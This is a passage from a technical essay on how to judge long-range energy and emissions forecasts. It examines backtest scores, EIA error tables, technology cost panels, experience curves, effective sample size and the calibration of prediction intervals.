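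Oyinlola and colleagues explain the negative R² as a known artefact of a series that hardly moves, which is partly right. R² compares a forecast with the average of the test years, which nobody could have known in advance, so a negative value does not show that the method was useless. But the same lack of movement explains the low MAPE. Russia's emissions stayed between about 1,500 and 1,800 million tonnes for the whole period, so almost any method that projects something close to the latest value would have a small percentage error. The study does not report a skill score against a persistence forecast, which would have shown whether the method added anything.

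The study then uses tiny differences in these scores to choose a method for forecasting the next 37 years. For Russia, the chosen method had an average error of 50.98 million tonnes and the second-best had 51.07 million. The chosen method is a version of the second-best one designed for seasonal data, although annual totals have no seasons.

The scores for Brazil have a more basic problem, as all 12 (four for each of three methods) are identical to those for China. The best method's average error is 510 million tonnes, but Brazil emitted only 478 million tonnes in 2023, so the error can't be the reported 4.72% of its emissions. The figures are consistent for China, which emitted 11,397 million tonnes. The Brazilian scores are almost certainly a copy of the Chinese ones, which leaves the projection for Brazil without any published test. Oyinlola and colleagues noticed the "shared numerical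 pattern" but still took it as a reason to choose the same method for Brazil. They also write that a type of neural network did best on complicated series, but give no scores for it.

China's emissions grew by about 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2023, but by only 1.9% a year from 2014. Over the 37 years to 2060, the first rate would multiply emissions by about seven and the second would double them. A five-year test would favour the slower rate because it fits the test years better. But the projection for 2060 depends on whether growth stays at 1.9%, stops or turns into a decline, and the test would not show which will happen.

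### When a longer test reverses the ranking

Royal, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) scored the same methods over both short and long periods, on hourly electricity use at university campuses, in *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting*. They measured error as the root mean square error divided by the average load.

A study at the University of California, Davis compared a plain regression, based on inputs such as temperature, occupancy and the academic calendar, with a hybrid model. The hybrid allows curved relationships and adds a time-series model of any pattern left in its errors.

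| Method (Davis campus) | Error, one-year test (six years of training) | Error, six-year test (one year of training) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 1.91% | 8.95% |
| Hybrid model | 0.43% | 9.63% |

In the one-year test, the hybrid's error was less than a quarter of the regression's. In the six-year test, the regression did slightly better, and the researchers chose it for that campus. Between the two tests, the hybrid's error grew 22-fold and the regression's less than fivefold. The hybrid's larger increase is plausible because recent errors help predict the next few days or weeks but carry almost no information about a day five years later.

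However, Royal and colleagues had only seven years of data, so their six-year test left one year for training, compared with six years for the one-year test. Some of the increase in error therefore comes from the shorter training period. The ranking at six years was also close, and a different campus might have given a different result. The comparison does show that a large lead in a one-year test can disappear completely in a six-year test.

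At the Colorado School of Mines, where the data cover 12 years, the best hybrid model had an error of 0.43% over one year and 9.1% over 11 years. In the last year of the longer test, its estimate of annual energy use was 15.5% too low. The campus was growing throughout, and a model trained on a single year had little chance of learning the growth rate. The tests also used actual weather, so a real 11-year forecast would have had another source of error.

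For the third campus, Clemson University, the team had only 2.4 years of data. They tested two models on one year and then used one of them to make a five-year forecast. They state that a test of the first year cannot establish which model is best for later years.

### A spread that shrinks at long horizons

Because long tests are scarce, readers sometimes look instead at how an agency's errors vary with the horizon. EIA publishes a table of the standard deviation of its projection errors at each horizon. For most quantities the standard deviation grows at first, but for some it then falls. For the price of imported crude oil, the standard deviation of log errors rises from 0.046 in the first projected year to 0.813 at ten years (H=9 in EIA's numbering), then drops to 0.515 at 16 years (H=15). Taken at face value, this would mean that EIA projects oil prices better 16 years ahead than ten.

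The two figures differ mainly because they come from different outlooks. By 2021, the ten-year outcome was known for the 20 outlooks of 1994 to 2013. Most of the earlier ones were far too low because they did not project the high prices of the 2000s, and all seven from 2007 to 2013 were too high because they projected that high prices would last. These opposite errors produce a large spread. The 16-year outcome was known only for the 14 outlooks of 1994 to 2007, and 13 of those were too low. Six of the seven outlooks that were too high at ten years are missing from this group, so its errors look more alike.

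A standard deviation measures how far the errors scatter around their own average, so it leaves out any error that the projections share. The individual errors in EIA's price table make it possible to put the shared part back:

| Horizon | Outlooks | Average log error | Spread (standard deviation) | Root mean square log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 | −0.26 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 16 years | 14 | −0.62 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

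The root mean square includes both the shared error and the scatter, and it is nearly the same at the two horizons, where the typical projection was wrong by a factor of more than two. At 16 years, the average projection was a little over half the actual price. The 14 outlooks cover 29 years, which is too short for two separate 16-year windows, so even the 0.80 reflects little more than a single episode.

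Solar generation is a more extreme case. The spread at 15 years is only 0.002 because just two outlooks, those of 2007 and 2008, can be compared with actual output that far ahead, and they were wrong by almost the same percentage. The small spread therefore doesn't show that EIA can project solar output 15 years ahead to within a fraction of a percent. For total energy consumption, the spread hardly changes between 10 years (7.4%) and 15 years (8.1%), while the average absolute error nearly doubles, from 9.2% to 17.1%.

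The entry for economic growth falls for another reason. EIA scores GDP by its average growth rate since the start of the projection, and good and bad years partly cancel in a long average. The spread of errors in that rate declines from 1.1 percentage points at two years to 0.8 at sixteen. But an error of 0.8 points a year, compounded over 15 years, puts the level of GDP off by about 13%, so smaller growth-rate errors at longer horizons do not show that projections become more accurate.

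### One long test is one trial

Garrett (2016), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, reports a 50-year hindcast of world energy use and economic output. The model treats the world economy as a physical system whose energy use is proportional to all the output it has ever produced, adjusted for inflation. Between 1970 and 2010, the ratio of energy use to this cumulative output varied by about 1%.

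In the model, the growth rate of energy use, $\eta$, follows an S-shaped curve. New technology and newly discovered reserves push it up at a rate $\eta_{\text{tech}}$, and diminishing returns hold it back:

$$\frac{d\ln\eta}{dt} = \eta_{\text{tech}} - 2\eta$$

Garrett used data from the 1950s to set $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ at 5.1% a year, then ran the model forward from 1960. It predicted that energy use would grow by 2.3% a year between 2000 and 2010, and the actual figure was 2.4%. Assuming that the growth rate of the 1950s would persist gives 1.0%. Garrett calculates a skill score of 96% relative to that benchmark, and 91% for the growth of world output.

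This is an impressive result, and few energy models have attempted anything like it. But the test covers only one starting year and one decade of outcomes. The model calculates energy and output from the same curve, so their scores are not separate successes. As in any hindcast, Garrett also knew the outcome when designing the model.

As a rough illustration, suppose half of all candidate models are sound, a sound model passes a 50-year test 90% of the time, and an unsound one passes 30% of the time. A single pass raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 75%. Three independent passes would raise it to 96%, but they would require 150 years of outcomes.

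Garrett's own checks also give a reason for doubt. The hindcast assumes that $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ stayed constant at 5.1%. Garrett's separate estimates, based on data on energy reserves, raw materials and inflation, were 7.0% a year for 1950 to 1970, 0.8% for 1970 to 1990 and 1.4% for 1990 to 2010. Garrett suggests that the hindcast worked anyway because the burst of discoveries after the Second World War took decades to spread through the economy.

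That may be right, but then the successful hindcast does not show which rate to use from now on. Starting from the 2.2% growth rate of 2000 to 2010, the equation puts world energy use in 2050 at about 2.6 times its 2010 level if $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ is 5.1%, and about 1.8 times if it is 1.4%. Garrett acknowledges that the coming century may be harder to forecast because the effect of those discoveries has nearly ended.

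### What a short test is good for

Short tests are useful for estimating the size of yearly shocks because there are many of them. After the first 20 years of training, the series from 1965 to 2025 contains 41 separate one-year tests, enough to estimate the typical shock to within about 11%. The forecaster can put that figure into the error formula to roughly estimate the 25-year error. If shocks last and growth stays constant, this is a better use of the data than quoting the five-year score as if it applied to 2050.

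A five-year MAPE needs a larger correction than the threefold increase in typical error between years 5 and 25, because it averages the fifth year's error with the smaller errors of earlier years. With growth estimated from 20 yearly changes, the formula gives an average absolute error at 25 years of about four times the five-year MAPE. A MAPE of 6%, like the one in Ecuador, therefore corresponds to an average error of about 25% at 25 years. This assumes that a single five-year test measured the typical error well, but one test can easily be off by a factor of two.

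A short test can also show that a modeller's assumptions are wrong. If a modeller believes that the typical five-year error is 5% and the test gives 20%, then either the shocks are much larger than assumed or the growth rate has shifted. Either would make the 25-year projection less reliable. A test can also catch plain mistakes if someone checks that the numbers are possible, as with Brazil's emissions.

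A pass is much less informative than a failure like that. In the earlier example, 1% and 2% growth would probably both pass a five-year test, and a planner would still not know whether demand in 25 years will be 128 or 164. This hardly matters for decisions that depend only on the next five years, such as how much fuel to contract for, and the five-year score is the right one to use for those.

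## Using many data series to make up for a short history

A single energy series that starts in 1965 contains little more than one independent 25-year test, but a researcher can test the same method on many series. Fifty products with 20 years of data each provide 1,000 product-years of data. How much this helps depends on which products they are and how similar their histories were.

Farmer and Lafond used cost data for many technologies to test whether the errors of their trend method grow with the horizon as their formula predicts.

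### Pooling 53 technologies

They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database whose compilers collected the cost series they could find in the literature. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values. Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, among them solar modules and Danish wind turbines, but also transistors, beer and polystyrene. The test then went like this:

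1. Pick a technology and a cutoff year, and average the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of its cost.
2. Extend that rate of change to every later year in the series.
3. Record the log error at each horizon.
4. Move the cutoff forward a year and repeat until the series ends, then do the same for the next technology.
5. Divide each error by the typical size of that technology's yearly shocks, estimated from the same five changes.
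6. Average the squared results at each horizon across all the technologies, and compare them with the formula.

The division in step 5 makes the technologies comparable. Transistor costs typically deviated from their trend by about 24% a year, and milk costs by about 2%. A log error of 0.24 is therefore one typical yearly deviation for transistors but about twelve for milk. Without the division, computer hardware would dominate the average.

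Farmer and Lafond fitted each trend to only five changes, a very short history, to get as many forecasts as possible. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for horizons of up to 20 years.

Those forecasts are spread very unevenly. The number a series can supply grows roughly with the square of its length, so the US milk series, which covers 79 years, accounts for 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts. Only nine technologies have any forecasts at a 20-year horizon, and milk supplies 54 of the 121. At 25 years, six technologies remain (milk, transistors, memory chips, solar modules, aluminium and magnesium), and more than half of the 88 forecasts are for milk. Farmer and Lafond found that the results changed little when they gave every technology equal weight or dropped half of the technologies at random. That is reassuring for horizons of about ten years, but reweighting cannot make up for the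 47 technologies that have no forecasts at 25 years.

### Testing with simulated histories

The forecasts also overlap, so a standard significance test, which treats them as separate evidence, would be far too confident.

Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap between forecasts by using surrogate data, which are artificial series generated by the model being tested. For each technology, they simulated a cost history with the same length, average rate of change and typical shock as the real one. They ran the whole test on the artificial histories, with the same cutoffs and horizons, and repeated this thousands of times. Because the artificial forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, the variation between runs shows how far the real results could stray from the formula by chance. If the real errors fall outside the range that contains 95% of the runs, the model is probably wrong.

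The simplest version of the model, in which shocks are unrelated from one year to the next, failed this test because it predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond then let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year, using a single carry-over parameter for all 53 technologies. With that parameter set to 0.63, the predicted errors agreed with the real ones at every horizon from one to 20 years, although only just at one year. The overall distribution of errors also passed, since 16% to 21% of the simulated runs, depending on the measure of distance, were at least as far from the predicted shape as the real errors were.

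However, they chose 0.63 because it matched these same errors, so the good match is partly a result of tuning. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost series, the average was about 0.25, and that value failed the same test. The growth of the errors with the horizon is better evidence, because changing this one parameter shifts the whole curve up or down but barely changes its shape. The tuning also makes little difference at long horizons when the history used for fitting is reasonably long, since the typical error is then only about 14% larger with 0.63 than with 0.25.

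Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than the method forecast, though few technologies have data at those horizons. The errors also shrank by roughly the amount the formula predicts as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the fitting period from four changes to 16. If rates of improvement had shifted a lot over time, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

They applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year. The central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15. Their formula gives a 95% range of roughly $0.02 to $1.13, and a 5% chance that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. So even after thousands of test forecasts, the method supports only the claim that one technology's cost 17 years ahead will probably be within a factor of seven or eight of the central forecast.

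### Experience curves, with future production given

Many energy models tie costs to production instead of time. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, assumes that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles. The estimated fall for solar modules is 23% per doubling. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this assumption in the same way on 51 of the 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown.

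At each cutoff, the method received the actual cumulative production of every later year. Even so, its errors were only slightly smaller than those of the simple time trend. Cumulative production grows at a nearly constant rate, so knowing it adds little to knowing the year. For acrylic fibre, for example, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 13 percentage points for production but only 2 for cumulative production.

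As with other tests that use actual drivers, the score leaves out any error in projecting them. Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative production of solar modules to double four times by some future year, but it doubles only twice. If the 23% rule is exactly right, the forecaster predicts a cost of 35% of today's and the actual cost is 59%, so the forecast is about 41% too low. Lafond and colleagues' method would give the rule an error of zero, because it uses actual production.

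The test also cannot show whether making more of a product lowers its cost. Production rose steadily over time for most of these products, so either production or time could be the better predictor of cost if production left that trend, as it would if a government suddenly subsidised a technology. Falling costs can also raise production, and Lafond and colleagues stress that they have not established a causal link.

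Some of the individual curves are also implausible. For most products the records start long after production did, so the researchers estimated the earlier output by assuming it had grown at the same rate as later output. This assumption makes a large difference for a slow-growing product. Cumulative milk production rose by only 0.7% a year, so it would take about a century to double, and the fitted curve implies that a doubling would cut the cost by 83%. The milk series also uses a measure of performance as a stand-in for cost.

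### Technologies chosen because they got cheaper

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen. Six were energy technologies, more than from any other sector: nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, combined-cycle gas plants and Brazilian ethanol. Solar modules, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal electricity were the only four of the original ten energy technologies to stay in. Of the 53 technologies that remained across all sectors, 39 are products that the researchers class as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium.

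They applied this filter to each complete series, including the years after the cutoffs. With 20 yearly changes and typical shocks of 10%, a technology had to get cheaper by about 3% a year on average to pass. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would usually fail, even though a method based on past trends would forecast that reversal badly. The errors for the 53 are therefore probably smaller than those a forecaster would have made at the time by applying the method to every technology that then looked promising.

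The researchers were open about studying only technologies that improve, which is a reasonable choice. But the method does not require falling costs, and a test on all 66 technologies would have been more convincing. Dropping half of the 53 at random does not answer this objection, because the 13 that did not improve had already been excluded. The database was also selective before the researchers filtered it. Its compilers drew on published experience curves, and people tend to publish these for products whose costs fall as production grows. Lafond and colleagues themselves warn of a "strong sample bias".

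Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. The panel results apply to the minority that keep improving, so the forecaster has to know which group a new technology belongs to before it has much of a record.

One possible way to estimate how fast a technology will improve is to ask experts about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, then converted the ratings into ranges for the rate of improvement. For concentrating solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83%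 to 100% of the actual costs. This is promising, but the study tested only three technologies this way, and all three have well-known histories that may have influenced the ratings.

### From single costs to the whole energy system

Way and colleagues used the experience-curve method to estimate the cost of a global switch to clean energy. They first tested it from past cutoffs on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity), again using the deployment that actually followed. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were worse, but their ranges were also very wide because the record was short and volatile.

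They contrast this with 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that run integrated assessment models. On average, these projections had the cost of solar power systems falling by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had it falling by as much as 6% a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a drop of about 80%, compared with 23% in the average projection.

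The contrast is not entirely fair, because the integrated assessment models had to project deployment as well as cost, and their projections of solar deployment were far too low. Way and colleagues also mention a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on an experience curve, that was far more accurate than the models' projections. A real forecast is better evidence than a backtest, but this is only one forecast, and it is for the technology that surprised people most.

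The team used the cost forecasts to calculate a probability of about 80% that a rapid transition would be cheaper than staying with fossil fuels. This probability reflects uncertainty about costs along deployment paths that the researchers wrote themselves, with energy services growing by 2% a year. They say they do not try to forecast deployment. The paths also run to 2070, 50 years past the data, while the tests behind the method only check forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The team used a different model for coal, oil and gas prices, in which prices drift back towards a long-run average, so the tests on 50 improving technologies are not evidence for the fossil fuel side of the comparison.

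The choice of curve is another source of uncertainty that the panel cannot resolve. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, tried several defensible assumptions about how experience spreads between regions and between variants of the technology. The projected costs differed materially even when each doubling of experience cut costs by the same percentage. Lafond and colleagues fitted one curve to each product, so their results don't show which of these assumptions to use.

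### Models against experts

Expert forecasts are the main alternative to extending a trend. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, explains that they are often all analysts have for an emerging technology, because nobody has collected any data yet.

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took the ranges experts had given in past surveys for six energy technologies, generated forecasts from the same sort of trend and experience-curve models, and checked both against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer. The experts may have been overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 are also generally narrower than the models'.

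But both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found signs of something similar earlier. In five of eight energy-related technologies, including installed solar panels, costs began to fall faster per doubling than before, and the researchers linked each change at least partly to government deployment programmes.

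Farmer and Lafond's long-horizon errors went in the opposite direction, with costs falling more slowly than forecast. Much of their evidence comes from data series on chemicals that end around 1972. We can't safely infer the direction of future errors from either result.

### How common shocks shrink a panel

Six technologies that all err in the same direction in the same year are not six independent tests. The formula for the effective number of trials, used earlier for overlapping forecasts of one series, works here as well. Take $n$ series over the same period, and suppose the errors of any two have the same correlation $r$. The sum of all the correlations then consists of $n$ ones and $n(n-1)$ copies of $r$, and the formula becomes

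$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Suppose a modeller tests a method on energy demand in 100 countries and the errors have a correlation of 0.3. This is plausible, since recessions and oil shocks hit many countries at once. The 100 tests then carry as much information about the method's bias as $100/(1+29.7)$, or 3.3, independent ones. Adding countries hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$:

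| Correlation between errors | 10 series | 50 series | 100 series | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Overlap in time reduces this further. A series from 1965 to 2025 allows 17 forecasts at 25 years, but together they are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. If the countries' yearly shocks are correlated at 0.3, the two reductions multiply, and the panel's 1,700 forecasts are equivalent to about 3.3 × 1.3, or roughly four, independent forecasts.

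Correlation between countries reduces the effective sample size less for some questions, such as how large the errors typically are. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their squares have a correlation of only $r^2$, or 0.09 here, so the 100 countries give about as much information about typical error size as ten independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond's main result concerns the size of errors, so it is more robust than their finding about direction.

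A panel is also much better for testing forecasts of the differences between its members. Subtracting the average error of all 100 countries from each country's error removes most of the shared shock, and the remaining errors show whether the method can distinguish fast-growing countries from slow ones. But the shared error is what matters for a projection of world demand in 2050.

Farmer and Lafond's simulations account for overlap within each series, but they generate each technology's history separately and so include no shocks shared across technologies. Although the researchers removed near-duplicate series, the data for many of the chemicals come from a single book published in 1972, and the chemicals' makers bought similar raw materials and sold to the same growing economies. If the errors for these chemicals were correlated, the range of results that chance could produce is wider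 than in the simulations. The version with a carry-over of 0.63 would still pass, but the rejection of the lower value would be less secure.

Readers can roughly check a panel test without estimating $r$. They can average the errors of all the series at each cutoff and see how often the average changes sign between cutoffs far enough apart that the forecast periods don't overlap. If the forecasts for nearly all the countries are too high from one cutoff and too low from the next, the test contains about two trials, however many countries it covers.

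### Costs are easier than quantities

Even perfect data on the costs of many technologies would be weak evidence about how much energy people will use. Farmer and Lafond write that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from steady exponential growth. They nevertheless extended solar energy's past growth as an illustration, without an error estimate, and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That was far too high. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) projected that solar would supply about 12% of *electricity* in 2030, and electricity is only part of energy use.

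The error formula may not apply either, because it assumes that shocks last. Way and colleagues note that shocks to fossil fuel prices persist for roughly a decade, but that over longer periods prices tend to return towards their old level. If so, the formula would overstate the error at 25 years.

Jakhmola and colleagues use the records of many countries to project total world deployment. New technologies usually follow an S-shaped curve, with growth that speeds up and later levels off. A curve fitted to the early years gives a very unreliable estimate of the final level, because the data contain no sign yet of what will slow the growth. A curve fitted just after the first slowdown can be too low, because in many countries growth picks up again when policy changes. But some countries started early and are already well past the first phase, so their records can be used to estimate the later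 part of the global curve.

The team simulated 13,000 artificial worlds of 150 countries each, in which every country's growth follows an S-curve with one or two bursts. They trained a machine-learning method on these worlds to predict the global path from incomplete national records, and then gave it the real records. With data up to 2015, it projected that onshore wind would supply 7.8% of the world's electricity in 2023, with the middle half of its projections between 7.1% and 8.8%. The actual share was 7%, at the bottom edge of that range. The projection for solar was also close. The method did better than simpler curve fits for onshore wind, solar, nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones.

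This is an advance on fitting one curve to the world total. But the 13,000 simulated worlds are used for training, and the tests against real data cover only five technologies. The wind and solar tests reach eight years ahead, while the team's projections run to 2050. The approach also depends on late adopters following the early ones, which include the countries that were most eager to build wind and solar power.

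## Checking whether prediction intervals are calibrated

Most of the tests described so far score a single projected path. A prediction interval also estimates how far the outcome might be from that path, and this estimate can be wrong even when the path is good. Intervals are calibrated if their coverage matches the stated probability, so that 90% intervals contain about nine in ten outcomes. Calibration is harder to check than the accuracy of the path, because a single outcome shows the size of one error but almost nothing about how often errors of that size occur.

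Some modellers calculate prediction intervals by fitting a curve or an equation to past data, measuring how far the data scatter around it, and using a formula or a simulation to estimate how far future values could stray. These intervals are only as good as the fitted curve or equation. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, also point out that a model's errors on new data tend to be larger than its errors on the data used to fit it, so these intervals are often too narrow.

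Other intervals come from past forecast errors. If an agency's ten-year projections have typically missed by 9%, a user can put a 9% margin around its newest one. Past errors include the effects of wrong equations, bad inputs and poor judgement, so the user doesn't have to model each cause. The method works for any forecaster with a track record, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

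Readers also treat the range between an outlook's scenarios as an interval. Even if the outlook gives no probability for that range, a tester can count how many outcomes fell inside it to see how reliable it is when used this way.

### Coverage, sharpness and CRPS

The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and the tester should calculate it separately at each horizon. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain every outcome one year ahead but only 80% of outcomes ten years ahead, average coverage across equal numbers of both is 90%, even though the ten-year intervals are too narrow.

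A forecaster could easily get 90% coverage without providing any useful information, by predicting that energy use will be "above zero" nine times out of ten and giving a range so narrow that it will almost certainly miss the tenth time. If two forecasters have equally good coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more useful. Statisticians call the narrowness of intervals sharpness.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, uses the whole forecast distribution instead of one interval. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to values at or below the actual one. If the forecast is a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the actual value is 120, the PIT is 0.977. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the distributions are too narrow. If they cluster in the middle, the distributions are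 too wide, and if they cluster at one end, the forecasts are biased. These patterns become clear only with dozens of outcomes.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards calibration and sharpness together. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent random draws from the forecast distribution, let $y$ be the actual value, and let $E$ stand for the average over many draws:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

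The term with $y$ measures how far the distribution lies from the outcome, and the subtracted term credits the forecaster for stating uncertainty. Lower scores are better. A single-number projection has no spread, so its CRPS equals its absolute error, and a tester can compare it directly with intervals.

For example, suppose an outlook has three scenarios for 2050, with values of 90, 100 and 110, and the tester treats them as equally likely. The actual value is 120. The scenarios miss by 30, 20 and 10, an average of 20. Two draws from the three scenarios can pair up in nine ways. Three pairs are identical, four differ by 10 and two differ by 20, so the average difference is 80/9, or 8.9. Half of that is 4.4, and the score is 20 − 4.4 = 15.6. Other forecasts would have scored as follows:

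| Forecast | CRPS if the actual value is 100 | CRPS if the actual value is 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 only | 0 | 20.0 |
| 90, 100, 110 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| 70, 100, 130 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 40, 100, 160 | 13.3 | 20.0 |

Adding a moderate range around the central projection makes the forecast's score slightly worse when the projection is right and better when it is wrong. The range from 40 to 160 contains both outcomes, but it is so wide that it never scores better than the projection of 100 alone.

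For a normal distribution with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score has an exact formula:

$$\text{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right], \qquad z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is its density at $z$. With a forecast of 100 and an actual value of 120, the CRPS is 17.2 for a standard deviation of 5, 14.5 for 10 and 12.0 for 20. A single CRPS means little because it depends on the units and on how hard the quantity is to predict, but it is useful for comparing methods on the same outcomes.

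### How little a few outcomes prove

Suppose a forecaster publishes ten independent 90% intervals and eight contain the outcome. Perfectly calibrated intervals would produce eight or fewer hits 26% of the time, so this result is little evidence against calibration. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of rejecting calibrated intervals can reject them only after six or fewer hits. If the true coverage were 70%, six or fewer hits would occur only 35% of the time, so the test would usually miss a serious fault.

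With about 70 independent outcomes, a tester would have a nearly 80% chance of noticing that intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes actually cover 80%. For 25-year forecasts, 70 tests that don't overlap would take 1,750 years.

A few outcomes can be enough to show that intervals are very badly calibrated, as in *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026*. The study fits Prophet to 47 series of emissions by region and sector, simulates the last three months of the year 2,000 times, and takes the middle 68% of the simulated annual totals as its interval. When it repeated the exercise for 2021 to 2025, the actual total fell outside the interval in all five years. If the years were independent, calibrated intervals would miss all five totals with a probability of 0.32⁵, or about 0.3%.

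The five test years are not fully independent, because the training periods overlap and a fault in the method could push several estimates in the same direction. In the extreme case where all five tests amounted to one, the probability would be 32%. The size of the misses also suggests that the interval is too narrow. The interval for 2026 is about 80 million tonnes wide. If that width were right, the average error would be around 30 million tonnes, but in the five tests it was 154 million.

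The simulation probably produces too little spread because it lets the trends of the 47 series deviate independently, so their deviations largely cancel in the global total. It also takes the daily scatter from the model's errors on its training data, after removing their average. The simulation therefore mostly leaves out persistent errors in one direction, which matter most for an annual total. An error of 1.7 million tonnes a day, less than 2% of daily emissions, adds up to 154 million tonnes over 92 days. Reusing the previous year's emissions for the same dates gave larger daily errors than Prophet, but its average error for the year was only 67 million tonnes.

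The researchers responded by widening the 2026 interval at both ends by 264 million tonnes, the furthest that any of the five outcomes had fallen outside its interval. This changed the range for annual growth from between −0.2% and 0.0% to between −0.9% and +0.7%. The repair is sensible, and they could not have made it without the hindcasts. They attach no probability to the wider range, but if 2026 is like the five earlier years, it has a one-in-six chance of producing the largest miss, so the range should contain the outcome roughly five times in six.

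### What overlapping horizons do to these tests

The five tests of CO2 emissions at least cover separate months, whereas long-horizon intervals overlap, so their hits and misses come in runs. If 90% intervals were calibrated and independent, six misses in a row would have a probability of one in a million. But one unexpected development, such as the decline of US coal power, can make all six overlapping intervals miss, so the probability is much closer to one in ten. Likewise, intervals that are far too narrow can pass every test for years if nothing unusual happens.

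If shocks last and follow a normal distribution, checking 90% intervals from 20 consecutive cutoffs at a ten-year horizon is equivalent to running between four and five independent tests, because the forecast periods overlap. The typical error in measured coverage is then about 14 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 20 independent tests. An observed coverage of 76% would therefore not be unusual for calibrated intervals.

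At a 25-year horizon, a series from 1965 to 2025 allows 17 cutoffs, which are equivalent to about two independent tests of coverage. That is slightly more than the 1.3 for bias, because a hit or miss depends on the size of the error, not its direction. But even intervals with a true coverage of 50% would pass both tests a quarter of the time.

Testing one outlook at many horizons does not solve the problem either. Its errors at 11 and 12 years share 11 years of shocks, so a single recession can put the outcomes outside the interval at both horizons.

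### Intervals from EIA's past errors

Kaack and colleagues ran the main test of this approach for long-range energy projections. They took 18 quantities from EIA's retrospective reviews and used data for 1985 to 2002 to estimate how uncertain the projections were. They then scored those estimates on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, with outcomes through 2015. They left out the 2009 outlook because EIA had revised its Reference case without revising the scenarios to match. The longest horizon was 12 years by their count, or 13 as defined here.

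They compared four ways of putting a distribution around EIA's Reference case:

- **Past errors as they were.** The errors of earlier projections at the same horizon form the distribution. If EIA has usually been too high, this also shifts the centre downwards.
- **Centred past errors.** The method is the same, except that it subtracts the median error, so that the Reference case stays in the middle.
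- **Normal distribution from past errors.** A bell curve around the Reference case, with the standard deviation of the past errors.
- **Normal distribution from past changes.** A bell curve whose standard deviation comes from how much the quantity itself has changed over periods of the same length. This needs no record of earlier forecasts.

For every quantity, they averaged the CRPS over horizons of two to nine years, where each score had at least five outcomes behind it. They also repeated the exercise without the 2015 data:

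| Method | Quantities for which it was best | Without the 2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Past errors as they were | 2 | 2 |
| Centred past errors | 4 | 4 |
| Normal distribution from past errors | 9 | 6 |
| Normal distribution from past changes | 3 | 6 |

The normal distribution from past errors came first or second for 14 of the 18 quantities, and Kaack and colleagues recommend it to EIA. But its lead over the other normal distribution depends on a single year of data. Their CRPS differed by only 0.2% for gas consumption and about 1% for gas prices. The 18 quantities also include the prices of oil, gas and coal twice, in current and constant dollars, so two of the nine wins are for the price of gas. The study is good evidence for using one of the normal distributions, but weak evidence for choosing between them.

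As with the central projections, correcting for EIA's past bias helped only for coal production and residential energy use. All four methods start from the Reference case, so the study does not show how intervals around a persistence forecast would have scored, although persistence was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities.

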